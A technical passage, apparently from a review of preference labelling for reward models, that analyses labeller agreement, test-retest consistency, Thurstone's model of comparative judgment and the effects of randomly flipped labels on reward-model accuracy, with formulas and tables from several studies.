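where Z measures the difference between the two responses in length, lists, headings and bold text. They fitted α and β to the judges' choices on each test set, so that the formula itself could account for any taste for long answers. This lowered the loss considerably for the chatbot users and for GPT-4, and the effect grew with more training and larger models, as the explanation predicts. With the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model also did better than the 7-billion one, except for a slight deficit on GPT-4's judgements.

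However, correcting for style didn't make the loss fall as data was added, and Wang and colleagues call this an open question. HelpSteer2 is the hardest case for their explanation. Its labellers followed strict guidelines, and correcting for style barely changed the loss. If style were the main obstacle, more data should have helped more clearly here than on the other subjective tests, but it didn't. The team suspects conflicts over other qualities but measured only length and formatting.

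Overconfidence could explain some of the rising losses. Suppose a reward model picks the right response 65% of the time. If its score gaps match that accuracy, its average loss is 0.65. If the gaps become three times as wide, its accuracy stays the same but its loss rises to 0.80. Fitting α removes this problem by rescaling the gaps, so overconfidence can't explain the lack of improvement after the correction.

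Some of the test labels are also wrong. In one pair, a user asked a chatbot to prove or disprove that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The user preferred a response that claimed to prove it over one that disproved it by noting that 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The reward model scored the correct response 2.6 higher, which gives a loss of about 2.7 on this pair. Wang and colleagues hand-picked this example, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

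A mismatch between forum voters and chatbot users is at least as plausible an explanation as style. After training on 800,000 forum pairs, a 7-billion-parameter reward model predicted the chatbot users' choices 62.8% of the time. The same base model reached about 66% after training on RLHFlow, a preference dataset of the same size. Accuracy on this test could therefore still improve, but the forum votes were poorly suited to improving it.

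The reward models also learned something from the forum pairs that the flat curves don't show. In the earlier comparison of training sets, 7,000 preference labels worked better on these same choices when the model had first trained on forum votes. Wang and colleagues then trained two reward models on Alibaba's internal preference data, one starting from the forum-trained model, and used each to train a policy. Starting from the forum-trained model raised the policy's creative writing score from 73.5 to 78.1 on an internal benchmark. Creative writing is among the most subjective tasks, although the benchmark appears to rely on an AI judge.

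The choice of judge can determine where a curve peaks. The team had its reward models pick the best of 256 responses from a smaller Qwen model, and scored the picks on two benchmarks with AI judges. The 72-billion-parameter reward model did best on Alpaca Eval after training on 0.6 million pairs, but kept improving on Arena Hard until 10 million. Arena Hard's judge is instructed to value concise answers, while Alpaca Eval's is only asked which output is best from a human perspective. As training continued, the reward model picked shorter responses, which suited Arena Hard's judge better.

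Wang and colleagues conclude that better ways of collecting and modelling preferences matter more for progress on subjective tasks than additional pretraining data does. Their results support this for forum votes, but they did not vary the number of human labels on chatbot responses, so the experiment can't show that those labels stop helping.

### Where the plateaus are

When the test pairs come from the same source as the training labels, these experiments show diminishing returns but no clear plateau. Accuracy on summaries was still rising at 64,000 labels, and accuracy in Meta's work was still rising after many more labels than that. The rate of improvement varies a good deal between experiments.

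Plateaus do appear on other tests. Some tests leave little room for improvement, such as ordinary chat on RewardBench, where 7,000 pairs already gave 98%. In other cases, the training data lack the distinctions that decide the test, or favor qualities that the judges dislike. More of the same data then doesn't help, but different data might. A claim that labels have stopped working is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the dataset, model size and test. For example, the same 15 million forum pairs helped a large model on hard science questions, hurt a smaller one, and didn't improve either model's predictions of what chatbot users would choose.

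None of these curves shows that gains slow because the remaining pairs are hard to judge. A logarithmic curve has diminishing returns from the first label, long before the pairs become that difficult, and it has no kink at the point where labellers can no longer choose consistently. Meta's 54.7% accuracy on the closest pairs could mean that labellers have reached that point, but it could equally mean that the reward model hasn't yet learned differences the labellers can see. Distinguishing these explanations requires measurements of the labellers themselves.

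## How reliably people compare two responses

Two labellers who see the same pair of responses may choose differently because one of them is inconsistent and would choose differently if asked again next week. They may also have different tastes, so that one prefers a long answer and the other a short one, or one may not know enough about the subject to notice that a response is wrong. An agreement figure combines these causes, although they have different consequences for anyone deciding whether to buy more labels. Extra labels average out inconsistency, but they only measure a split in taste more precisely, and they don't make up for missing knowledge if all the labellers lack the same knowledge.

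### Separating the causes

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. A 356-word response lists factors to consider, while a 53-word response says that it depends on the person.

Suppose labellers split evenly on a pair of responses. They may not care much and pick at random, or half may always prefer the longer response and half the shorter one. Two labellers would agree 50% of the time in either case, so measuring agreement can't distinguish the cases. Researchers can distinguish them by showing each labeller the pair again. Labellers who picked at random will repeat their choice 50% of the time, while those with firm preferences will repeat it every time.

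The same idea works for less extreme cases. Let pᵢ be the probability that labeller i prefers response A, and let P be the average over all labellers. Test-retest consistency is the average of pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)², agreement between two randomly chosen labellers is P² + (1 − P)², and the difference between them is

consistency − agreement = 2 · Var(pᵢ),

where Var is the variance across labellers. If half the labellers choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 50% of the time, consistency is 66% and agreement is 58%. The eight-point difference comes from taste, and the remaining distance to 100% comes from inconsistency. This assumes that labellers have forgotten their earlier answers, since remembering them would raise consistency.

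Missing knowledge can look like either of the other causes. A labeller who can't follow a proof might guess, which looks like inconsistency, or might always trust the response that sounds more confident, which looks like a matter of taste. Low agreement therefore doesn't mean the labellers were careless. High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either, because labellers who all trust the more confident response can agree with each other and all be wrong.

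### Agreement in seven comparisons

Most published agreement figures lie between 55% and 85%, but they measure different things. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often their labellers agreed with each other and with themselves. For InstructGPT, OpenAI measured only how often labellers agreed with each other, while Bai and colleagues compared Anthropic's researchers with its labellers. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which tested AI models as stand-ins for labellers, Dubois, Li and colleagues had four people label the same pairs. For *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu hired 50 people to judge pairs from Bai and colleagues' dataset and compared their choices with the existing labels. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues asked experts, nearly all of them computer scientists, to rank long research reports written by AI systems.

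| Project | Who the figure compares | Treatment of ties | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labellers | Left out | 72% | 50% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | Left out | 73% | 50% |
| InstructGPT | Two labellers | Allowed in rankings | 73% | 50% without ties |
| Bai and colleagues | A labeller and a researcher | Weakest preferences left out | 63% | 50% |
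| AlpacaFarm | One labeller and the majority of three others | No ties | 66% | 50% |
| Wu | A new labeller and the existing label | No ties | 56% | 50% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Two experts | A tie counts as an answer | 55% | 33% if all three answers are equally likely |

How researchers treat ties can easily move these figures by ten points. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs. They choose the same response in 60 pairs and opposite responses in 20, and in the last 20 only one of them calls a tie. Agreement is 75% if the researchers leave out the ties, 70% if they give half credit for them, and 60% if they count them as disagreements. Hwang and colleagues counted such ties as disagreements. They add that half credit would raise their figure from 55.0% to 82.9%, but this can't be right. Even half credit for all the other pairs would raise it only to 77.5%, though full credit for ties could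 produce 82.9%.

Comparing a labeller with a majority, rather than with one other person, also raises the agreement rate. If 75% of people prefer one response, two people agree 62.5% of the time, but one person agrees with the majority of three others 67% of the time. AlpacaFarm's 66% may therefore reflect about the same level of agreement as Bai and colleagues' 63%.

Agreement also makes preferences look weaker than they are. In terms of the margin m, the formula for agreement becomes

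agreement = ½ + 2m².

Squaring a small margin makes it much smaller. If every pair had the same margin, 63% agreement would mean that about 75% of labellers prefer the same response, and 72% agreement would mean that about 83% do. Even 55% agreement, without ties, would mean that about 66% do. The best accuracy a reward model can reach has to be calculated separately from such figures.

### What labellers disagree about

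Zhang and colleagues studied why labellers disagreed in two datasets. In MultiPref, four labellers compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five labellers scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out preferences from the scores for about 12,000 pairs. Labellers preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one labeller who thought it significantly better.

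The researchers also report weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It was fairly low for both MultiPref (0.27) and HelpSteer2 (0.39).

They read a sample of these disagreements and classified the likely reasons. One disagreement can have several.

| Likely reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
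| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Labellers can reasonably disagree about which response is better when the request is unclear. One user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response described the server's qualities in the first person, while the other printed a database prompt and waited for a command. A labeller who doesn't know which the user wanted has to guess, even after reading both responses carefully.

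Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their evidence shows that the responses differed in ways people can reasonably disagree about, but not that each labeller has stable preferences. Nobody asked the labellers to judge the same pairs again, and some might have chosen differently the second time. Classifying the reasons for disagreement also takes judgement. When three of the researchers independently assigned reasons to 100 new disagreements, their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

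Errors are the category most closely related to missing knowledge. Labellers can overlook a mistake, or notice it and disagree about how much it matters. Bai and colleagues didn't expect their labellers to do much fact-checking, and found that the labellers often preferred responses with broken web links.

Discussion can reduce this kind of disagreement. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, compared with about 65% on their hardest comparisons and 80% on their easiest. Some of them may have given in to a persuasive colleague, but if all their disagreements had been firm differences of taste, discussion should have raised agreement much less.

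Hwang and colleagues found a similar effect of knowledge. They went back to 151 cases in which an expert and an AI judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, and showed the expert the AI judge's reasons where these were available. Some questions were only near the expert's field, and others the expert had written from their own research. Experts kept their own answer about equally often on both kinds, but they switched to the AI judge's answer more often on questions near their field and called the difference subjective more often on questions they had written. Some of what looks like taste in people with partial knowledge may therefore be uncertainty about the facts.

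Experts can still differ in taste. One of the five experts ranked reports mostly by relevance and completeness, while another gave much more weight to citations, even though both had scored the reports on the same criteria.

### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains a rare direct test of labeller consistency. Labellers compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same recent model wrote both answers, but only one used personal information about the labeller. Three days later, ten labellers judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

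| First answer | Same side three days later | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 75% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 78% |

The pattern fits the idea that labellers are less consistent on close pairs, but 75 comparisons by ten people are far too few to establish this. The intervals for "much better" and "slightly better" overlap widely, and a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they treat the 75 answers as independent even though they came from ten people. A second answer of "about the same" also counted as a change, so someone answering at random would have scored below 50%.

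About a third of choices changed, even though people were judging answers to their own questions by their own tastes, and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. Some people may have had a good reason to change their choice, since a useful answer may no longer be useful a few days later.

Subtracting another project's agreement figure from this 68% would not give a valid measure of taste, because the formula requires both measurements on the same pairs. None of the projects in the agreement table reports both, so it is still largely unknown how much disagreement comes from taste and how much from inconsistency.

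Wu's main experiment tested whether labellers notice when someone replaces their choice with its opposite. Each of the 50 labellers saw 20 pairs and chose the better response in each. After some choices, a new page displayed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four occasions per person, the page displayed the response they had rejected. Labellers objected in only 9% of these 200 cases, so 91% of the swaps went unchallenged. (The experiment follows a 2005 study in which people chose between photographs of faces and mostly failed to notice similar swaps.)

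In one case, a labeller compared two responses to the question of why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the one about the planet Venus. When the other response, which says that Lucifer is a planet, appeared in its place, the labeller praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% probably overstates how many swaps people missed. The AI models that classified the justifications counted a swap as noticed only if the labeller wrote that the response was not the one they had chosen, not if they merely criticised it. 40% of the labellers showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected at the time described them in a questionnaire afterwards. Some people may have assumed that the website had a fault and carried on.

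The experiment also measures something different from test-retest consistency. Wu recorded each choice before making the swap, and didn't ask anyone to choose again. A person can forget which of two chatbot answers they picked a second ago and still pick the same one tomorrow. The result is better evidence against a common quality check, which is to ask labellers to explain their choices. A fluent explanation doesn't show that the labeller had a strong preference, or even that the explanation is about the response they chose. (In a separate experiment, Wu deliberately flipped labels to see how this affects reward models.)

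### Why close pairs are harder

The standard explanation for inconsistency on close pairs comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. His "A Law of Comparative Judgment" (1927) covers judgements such as which of two weights is heavier or which piece of handwriting is better. In his model, each item has a fixed quality, but a person's impression of it varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever item seems better at the time.

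In the simplest version, the impressions vary independently and by the same amount. If d is the difference in quality and s is the standard deviation of each impression, the probability of choosing the better item is

P = Φ(d / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When d is twice as large as s, the person chooses the better item 92% of the time. The figure falls to 76% when d equals s, 64% when it is half of s, and 56% when it is a fifth of s. The Bradley-Terry model gives almost the same curve, with a logistic function in place of the normal one. For small differences, halving d also halves the margin.

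The accuracy of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model has this general shape across all four grades of preference.

| Labeller's rating of the chosen response | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

A weak reward model could also explain the low figures, but Hwang and colleagues compared people's judgments directly. Two experts agreed 55.3% of the time on reports from the two leading systems, which were close in quality, and 73.1% of the time on reports from a strong system and a weak one. The exact gap is uncertain because the study spread 600 comparisons over 15 pairs of systems, or only about 40 per pair.

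Two responses of similar quality can be easier to compare, however, if their content is also similar. Thurstone's general formula allows a reader's impressions of the two to rise and fall together. If two essays are identical except for one paragraph, a reader in a bad mood will like both of them less, and the comparison will depend on that paragraph. If d is a fifth of s, the reader picks the better response 56% of the time when the impressions are independent, and 67% of the time when they have a correlation of 0.9.

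Stiennon and colleagues came close to testing this. They asked labellers to improve summaries with as few changes as possible. Other people then compared the edited versions with the originals and preferred the edited version 84% of the time. By the agreement formula, this preference is about as strong as on the project's ordinary pairs, although the differences were much smaller. People can judge small differences quite reliably when the responses are otherwise the same. The hardest pairs to judge are probably those in which the responses differ in many ways that roughly cancel out.

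### Do better models produce closer pairs?

Labellers usually compare responses from the latest policy or a few recent versions of it. According to one argument, preference labels must eventually stop working because training makes poor responses rarer, which leaves the remaining responses closer in quality. Under Thurstone's model, labellers would then choose less consistently, so each label would provide less information about which response is better. Progress would slow until people could no longer reliably tell which response is better.

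To see how quickly this could happen, suppose the quality of a policy's responses is normally distributed and the random variation in labellers' impressions stays constant. The table compares the standard deviations of response quality and of this random variation.

| Spread of response quality ÷ labeller's variation | Labeller picks the better response | Two labellers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 80% |
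| 1 | 75% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 52% |

In the bottom row, two labellers agree barely more often than they would by chance, but each still picks the better response 58% of the time. Labels can therefore contain information even when agreement is close to 50%.

There is some direct evidence that pairs get closer in quality as models improve. As Meta's chat model improved, the share of pairs that labellers rated "negligibly better" or unsure rose from batch to batch. On the summarisation project, researchers agreed least often when comparing two summaries from the same trained policy, and most often when comparing a summary from the untuned imitation model with one written by a person. This second result is weaker evidence for the argument, since two summaries from the same policy may be close simply because they share a source, not because the policy is good.

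The argument also assumes that developers keep collecting pairs in the same way. They can instead give the policy harder prompts, on which its responses still vary widely, or compare responses from different models. Labellers also become more consistent if they have more time or if the two responses differ in only one paragraph. But on harder prompts, labellers may not know enough to tell which response is better. Two 20-page research reports can differ greatly in quality and still look equally good to a person who doesn't know the field.

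### The price of a close comparison

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, works out how many judgements it takes to detect a preference. A conventional test allows a 5% chance of finding a preference where none exists, and a 90% chance of finding one that does. For these settings, the number of judgements is about

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4m²) ≈ 2.63 / m².

| Share who prefer the favourite | Margin | Judgements needed |
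|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.23 | 50 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 55% | 0.05 | about 1,050 |
| 52% | 0.02 | about 6,600 |

Lee leaves out ties, so these figures are a best case. They come from a standard calculation for any yes-or-no outcome, such as a coin toss.

Lee uses the formula to compare whole models, so each judgement concerns a different prompt and the margin describes how often people prefer one model's responses overall. The data came from Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous chatbots. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 judgements each, the median margin was 0.32, for which 26 judgements are enough. Six pairs had margins of 0.10 or less and typically needed about 500 judgements. These figures don't support Lee's claim that most comparisons have small margins. Lee says this is because clear comparisons attract more votes and are therefore over-represented among the 34 pairs.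 Near-ties were more common on a site for comparing code, where 41% of comparisons had margins of 0.10 or less.

Lee recommends estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. In one example, a pilot of 50 judgements finds a preference of 56%, which implies that about 730 judgements are needed. But the pilot's standard error is seven percentage points, so the true preference could easily be 50% or 65%. A pilot of this size can rule out a large margin, but it gives little information about how small the margin is.

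The margin between two models can be small even when their individual responses aren't close. Suppose everyone prefers model A's response on the same 55% of prompts and model B's on the other 45%. Any two labellers would agree on every pair, yet finding the better model would take about 1,050 judgements. Lee's formula therefore doesn't show that labellers can't tell good models' responses apart.

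The formula does apply to a single pair if many people judge it. Confirming that 55% of people prefer one response would then take about 1,050 labellers. Developers typically collect one label per pair, which is far too few to meet this standard when the preference is close. There are two good replies to the objection that this makes preference training unworkable.

### What a close pair still teaches

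One reply is that which response is better is not the only thing worth learning about a pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model has to learn the size of the gap between the scores, and close pairs are good for this. After n labels on a pair with preference probability p, the standard error of the estimated gap is about

1 / √(n · p(1 − p)).

Estimating the gap to within a standard error of 0.2 takes about 100 labels at a 55% preference and about 530 at 95%. After 100 labels on the 55% pair, it is still uncertain which response is ahead, but clear that neither is far ahead. Knowing this keeps training from pushing the policy hard towards one of two equally good responses. If the gap is small, choosing the wrong response also does little harm.

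Stiennon and colleagues found that labels their labellers gave with low confidence improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but that leaving them out made the model worse. Other teams discard such labels, as Bai and colleagues did with their weakest preferences, and so lose the information that the two responses were close.

In practice, reward models don't always learn which pairs are close. Zhang and colleagues trained one on every individual MultiPref label, including labels that conflicted. On new pairs with strong agreement, the model gave the response it scored higher an average 67% probability of being preferred. This fell, as it should, to 58% on pairs that most labellers called a tie. But when labellers preferred opposite responses, the model's scores were similar to those for pairs on which everyone agreed.

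The reply also depends on labellers seeing the differences that matter. Two versions of a program can look almost identical even when one has a security flaw. Labellers who don't know enough to spot the flaw will split evenly, and the reward model will correctly learn that they see no difference. Treating the pair as a near-tie is still a serious mistake, because one version is much worse.

The other reply is that a reward model pools information from many pairs, so the labels don't have to establish which response is better in any single pair. The earlier estimate of 800 labels for learning a slightly warmer tone relied on this, since each label could come from a different pair. Similarly, Lee's own calculation can show which model is better without establishing which response is better for any one prompt. For the same reason, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair,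 although they knew that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* learned from fewer than 300 clear preferences pooled across people, using about a dozen features such as length, headings and unwarranted assumptions about the user. It correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices made by people who were not in its training data, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the response without personal information.

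Even when labels are pooled across many pairs, halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed. If better policies do produce closer pairs, the number of labels needed for each further improvement will rise steeply. Returns would then diminish, but there is no fixed point at which progress must stop.

Pooling also requires the pairs to have something in common. A thousand labels can reveal a weak preference for warmth if warmth makes a small difference in the same direction each time. They can't reveal an overall preference on length if half of the labellers like long answers and the other half like short ones. The average margin is then zero, and 2.63 divided by zero squared has no finite value. More labels would help in that case only if the reward model also had information about the person asking.

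## Whether random labelling errors set a ceiling

A random error is a labelling mistake that is independent between labels, such as misreading a response or clicking the wrong button. When one labeller makes such a mistake, the next person to judge the pair is no more likely to make it. A reward model can become more accurate than the people who labelled its training data, because it learns from thousands of labels at once and the random errors in them largely cancel. Random errors do limit the score it can get on a test, because the test labels contain them too.

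### A perfect reward model on a noisy test

Suppose a reward model always gives the better response the higher score, and 30% of the test labels are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy is 70%, because accuracy counts matches with the test labels. A reward model that picks the better response 80% of the time gets 62%, and one that does so 90% of the time gets 66%. A real improvement of ten points therefore looks like four, and measured accuracy levels off at no more than 70% however good the reward model becomes. Measuring the full improvement would require cleaner test labels.

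A minority preference label may reflect a different taste rather than a mistake, but it lowers accuracy measured against individual labels in the same way. If the test used the majority view of a large panel instead, a reward model that always picked the more popular response would be right every time. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, distinguishes these two kinds of test and warns against comparing a score on one with a limit calculated for the other.

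### From agreement to the best possible accuracy

A reward model can be more accurate than the rate at which labellers agree with each other, although people often treat that rate as the limit. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on 73% of pairs, for example, but a reward model with 73% accuracy could still improve. The agreement rate does help narrow down where the limit lies.

If a share q of labellers prefer the more popular of two responses, a reward model can do no better than always pick that response, which matches a new label with probability q. An agreement rate of 73% is an average over many pairs, and different mixtures of pairs can produce it.

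If two labellers agree on 73% of pairs, a perfect reward model's accuracy could be anywhere from 73% to 84%, depending on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. At the low end, labellers are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. Both the model and a second labeller then match a given labeller's choice on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the others, which makes 73%. At the high end, in every pair, 84% of labellers prefer the same response. Two labellers still agree 73% of the time, but the model is right 84% of the time.

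No mixture falls outside this range. In terms of the margin m = q − ½, the earlier formula makes agreement ½ plus twice the average of m², while the best accuracy is ½ plus the average of m. Since m is never more than ½, m² is never more than m/2, and so agreement can't exceed the best accuracy. The average of m² is also at least the square of the average of m, which gives the upper end. Writing a for agreement,

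a ≤ best accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · √(2a − 1).

For 63% agreement the range is 63% to 75%, and for 56% agreement it is 56% to 67%.

The derivation assumes that labellers judge independently, that nobody calls a tie, and that the test labels come from the same group of people and the same kind of pairs as the agreement figure. InstructGPT's labellers could call ties, so its 73% fits only roughly. The derivation also assumes the reward model has no information about who is labelling. If half the labellers always prefer the longer response and half always prefer the shorter one, the limit is 50% for a reward model given only the text and 100% for one also told which labeller it has to predict.

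Wu's experiments suggest that a small reward model can predict a group's choices better than another person can. The 50 people Wu hired matched the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset 56% of the time. A reward model with 86 million parameters, trained on labels from that dataset, matched held-out labels about 67% of the time. The comparison is loose, because Wu's participants saw a selection of short responses and weren't the original labellers.

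The formula gives a range, and finding the exact limit takes many labels per pair. If 75% of people prefer one response, three labellers will all choose the same response 44% of the time, making preferences look unanimous when they aren't. Inoshita studied this problem with emotion labels, where people sort short texts into seven categories and each text has between three and four labels on average. Depending on the statistical method, the estimated share of errors that no classifier could avoid ranged from 26% to 39% on the same data. A widely used classifier had an error rate of 39%, so it had reached the limit according to the highest estimate but was still far from it according to the lowest. Inoshita defended only the claim that at least a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable. A claim that a reward model has reached the human ceiling deserves similar suspicion if it relies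 on one or two labels per pair.

### What random flips cost

Errors in the training labels have a different effect. Suppose that before training, each label has a probability ε of being swapped, so that the loser becomes the winner. If the margin on a pair was m, the margin among the flipped labels is

(1 − 2ε) · m.

If 30% of labels are flipped at random, an 80% preference for a response falls to 62%. The margin m shrinks, but the same response is still preferred as long as the fraction flipped, ε, is below one half. The number of labels needed to detect a preference grows with 1/m², so flipping multiplies that number by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

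| Labels flipped | Share of the margin that remains | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |
| 50% | None | No number is enough |

A rise in the error rate does more harm when the rate is already high. Going from no flipped labels to 10% has about the same effect as losing a third of the data, but going from 40% to 45% quadruples the number of labels needed. On a logarithmic learning curve, flips shift the whole curve to the right without lowering the performance it can eventually reach. At 30%, a team needs about 2.6 more doublings of the data to match the performance it would have had without flips.

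A mathematical result by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, supports this for direct preference optimisation, the variant that skips the reward model. They prove that the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one is at most of the order of

1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n),

where n is the number of labels and d is the number of parameters in the policy. Keeping this bound constant as ε rises means multiplying n by 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in the table. For any ε below one half, the bound also shrinks towards zero as n grows.

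The proof applies to a simplified policy and a corrected version of the loss. If L is the ordinary loss for the label as recorded and L′ is the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

((1 − ε) · L − ε · L′) / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the reward model scores A higher than B by 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. With 20% of labels flipped, the corrected loss is about −0.02 for a recorded A and 1.65 for a recorded B. If the true choice was A, the recorded label is A 80% of the time and B 20%, so the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with no flipped labels. The method requires the flip rate, which Chowdhury and colleagues assume is known. In practice, they suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data.

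### Asking three people

Another way to deal with random errors is to collect three labels per pair and keep the majority choice. If each labeller is right with probability q, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability q² · (3 − 2q).

| Each labeller is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|
| 84% | 93% |
| 75% | 84% |
| 55% | 57% |

Majority voting works well where labellers are already fairly reliable, but it does little for close pairs, where help is most needed. If each labeller is right 55% of the time, it takes about 160 labellers per pair for the majority to be right 90% of the time.

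Voting is also an expensive way to improve training data. If each label is 84% reliable, a majority vote of three is 93% reliable, so the margin rises from 0.34 to 0.43. By the 1/m² rule, the improved label is worth about 1.6 ordinary ones, but it requires three. A team that can easily generate new pairs should usually use the other two labels on those instead. Test sets are different because voting raises the highest score a reward model can get on them. All of this assumes that labellers make independent errors, since labellers who share a misconception will outvote the one who doesn't.

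### Flipping labels on purpose

When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. They report that performance is unaffected until they flip 30% to 40% of the labels, but the losses at 30% are larger than they look because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of that means falling to 63% and losing about a third of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 79% leaves it at 55%.

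The 79% came from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's data. The chat version of the same model kept 93%, possibly because Meta had already trained it on part of that dataset.

Wu ran a similar experiment on 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's dataset, leaving the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. To see how much the results varied by chance, Wu trained the small reward model five times at each flip rate. The table compares the accuracy the model lost with the loss of data that the formula predicts.

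| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost | Equivalent loss of data | Accuracy lost per halving of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 36% | 1.4 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 64% | 1.7 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 84% | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% | – |

The last column is fairly constant, as the formula predicts for a logarithmic learning curve. Its values are also plausible slopes, given the 1.1 points per doubling on the summarisation data and the 2.4 to 4.7 points on SafeRLHF. Reward models therefore seem to tolerate random errors largely because their learning curves are so flat. If the last 84% of the labels add only a few points of accuracy, random flips equivalent to losing 84% of the labels will lower accuracy by only a few points.

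The formula doesn't fully explain Shen and colleagues' results. In their scaling experiment, 10% to 25% of Anthropic's data was enough to reach 95% of the final accuracy. Flipping 30% of the labels should leave the equivalent of 16% of the data, but all four of their reward models then fell below that level of accuracy. One possible reason is that a large model can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones that a smaller set of correct labels would not contain.

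Anthropic's dataset already contained errors before any labels were flipped. Wu estimates the original error rate at 10% to 15%, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and labellers. This estimate seems too low. If both groups made independent errors at those rates, they would agree 75% to 82% of the time, and 63% agreement would require an error rate of about 25%. Flipping 30% of the labels would then raise the total error rate to about 40%. If so, the reward models tolerated more label errors than Wu's flip rates suggest.

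### A weaker signal at the same accuracy

Random flips shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores. These gaps affect the policy, but accuracy measures only which response scores higher. If 95% of people prefer A, the correct gap is 3. If 20% of the labels are then flipped, 77% favor A and the gap falls to 1.2. The reward model still ranks A first, so its accuracy on this pair is unchanged.

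Flips can have a large effect on the policy. In the earlier example of polite and rude answers, a score gap of 1 raised the share of polite answers from 5% to 89%. If flips halve the gap, the same training raises the share only to 39%. A developer who noticed this could fix it by halving β, which weakens the penalty for departing from the starting model. But flips don't shrink every gap by the same factor. At a flip rate of 20%, a gap of 3 shrinks by 60% and a gap of 0.2 by only 40%, so large advantages count for less relative to small ones than they would without flips.

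Both experiments found this shrinkage. In Shen and colleagues' work, predicted probabilities drifted towards one half sooner on Anthropic's data and on LMSYS, perhaps because those datasets had more errors to begin with. The reward models' calibration also improved. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the typical difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.18 to 0.09. Better calibration doesn't show that a reward model is better, since one that gave every pair a 50% probability would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell which response people preferred.

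Wu measured the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses. The small reward model's gap halved when 16% of labels were flipped, and the gap for a model with 2 billion parameters halved at 33%. Wu describes this as the loss of half the reward signal, but a reward model should learn somewhat smaller gaps from noisier labels. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3 should halve at a flip rate of about 15%, and a very small gap at 25%, so the larger model's gap shrank less than the formula predicts.

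Flipping labels also damaged the rankings themselves, which changing β can't repair. With 10% of labels flipped, the small reward model reversed its choice on 11% of the test pairs compared with the version trained on unflipped labels. With 30% flipped, it reversed 20%. Accuracy fell much less because many of the reversals from right to wrong were offset by reversals from wrong to right. The correlation between the model's scores and response length also rose, from 0.16 with no flips to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

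Wu then had the reward models choose the best of 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. This test depends only on rankings, so smaller gaps between scores can't affect it. A reward model trained on unflipped labels judged the choices. Choices made by a model trained on unflipped labels scored 0.335 higher than random choices. This advantage shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. The setup favours reward models that resemble the judge, so it probably exaggerates the harm at low flip rates. Every reward model, even the one trained on random labels, gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates increased.

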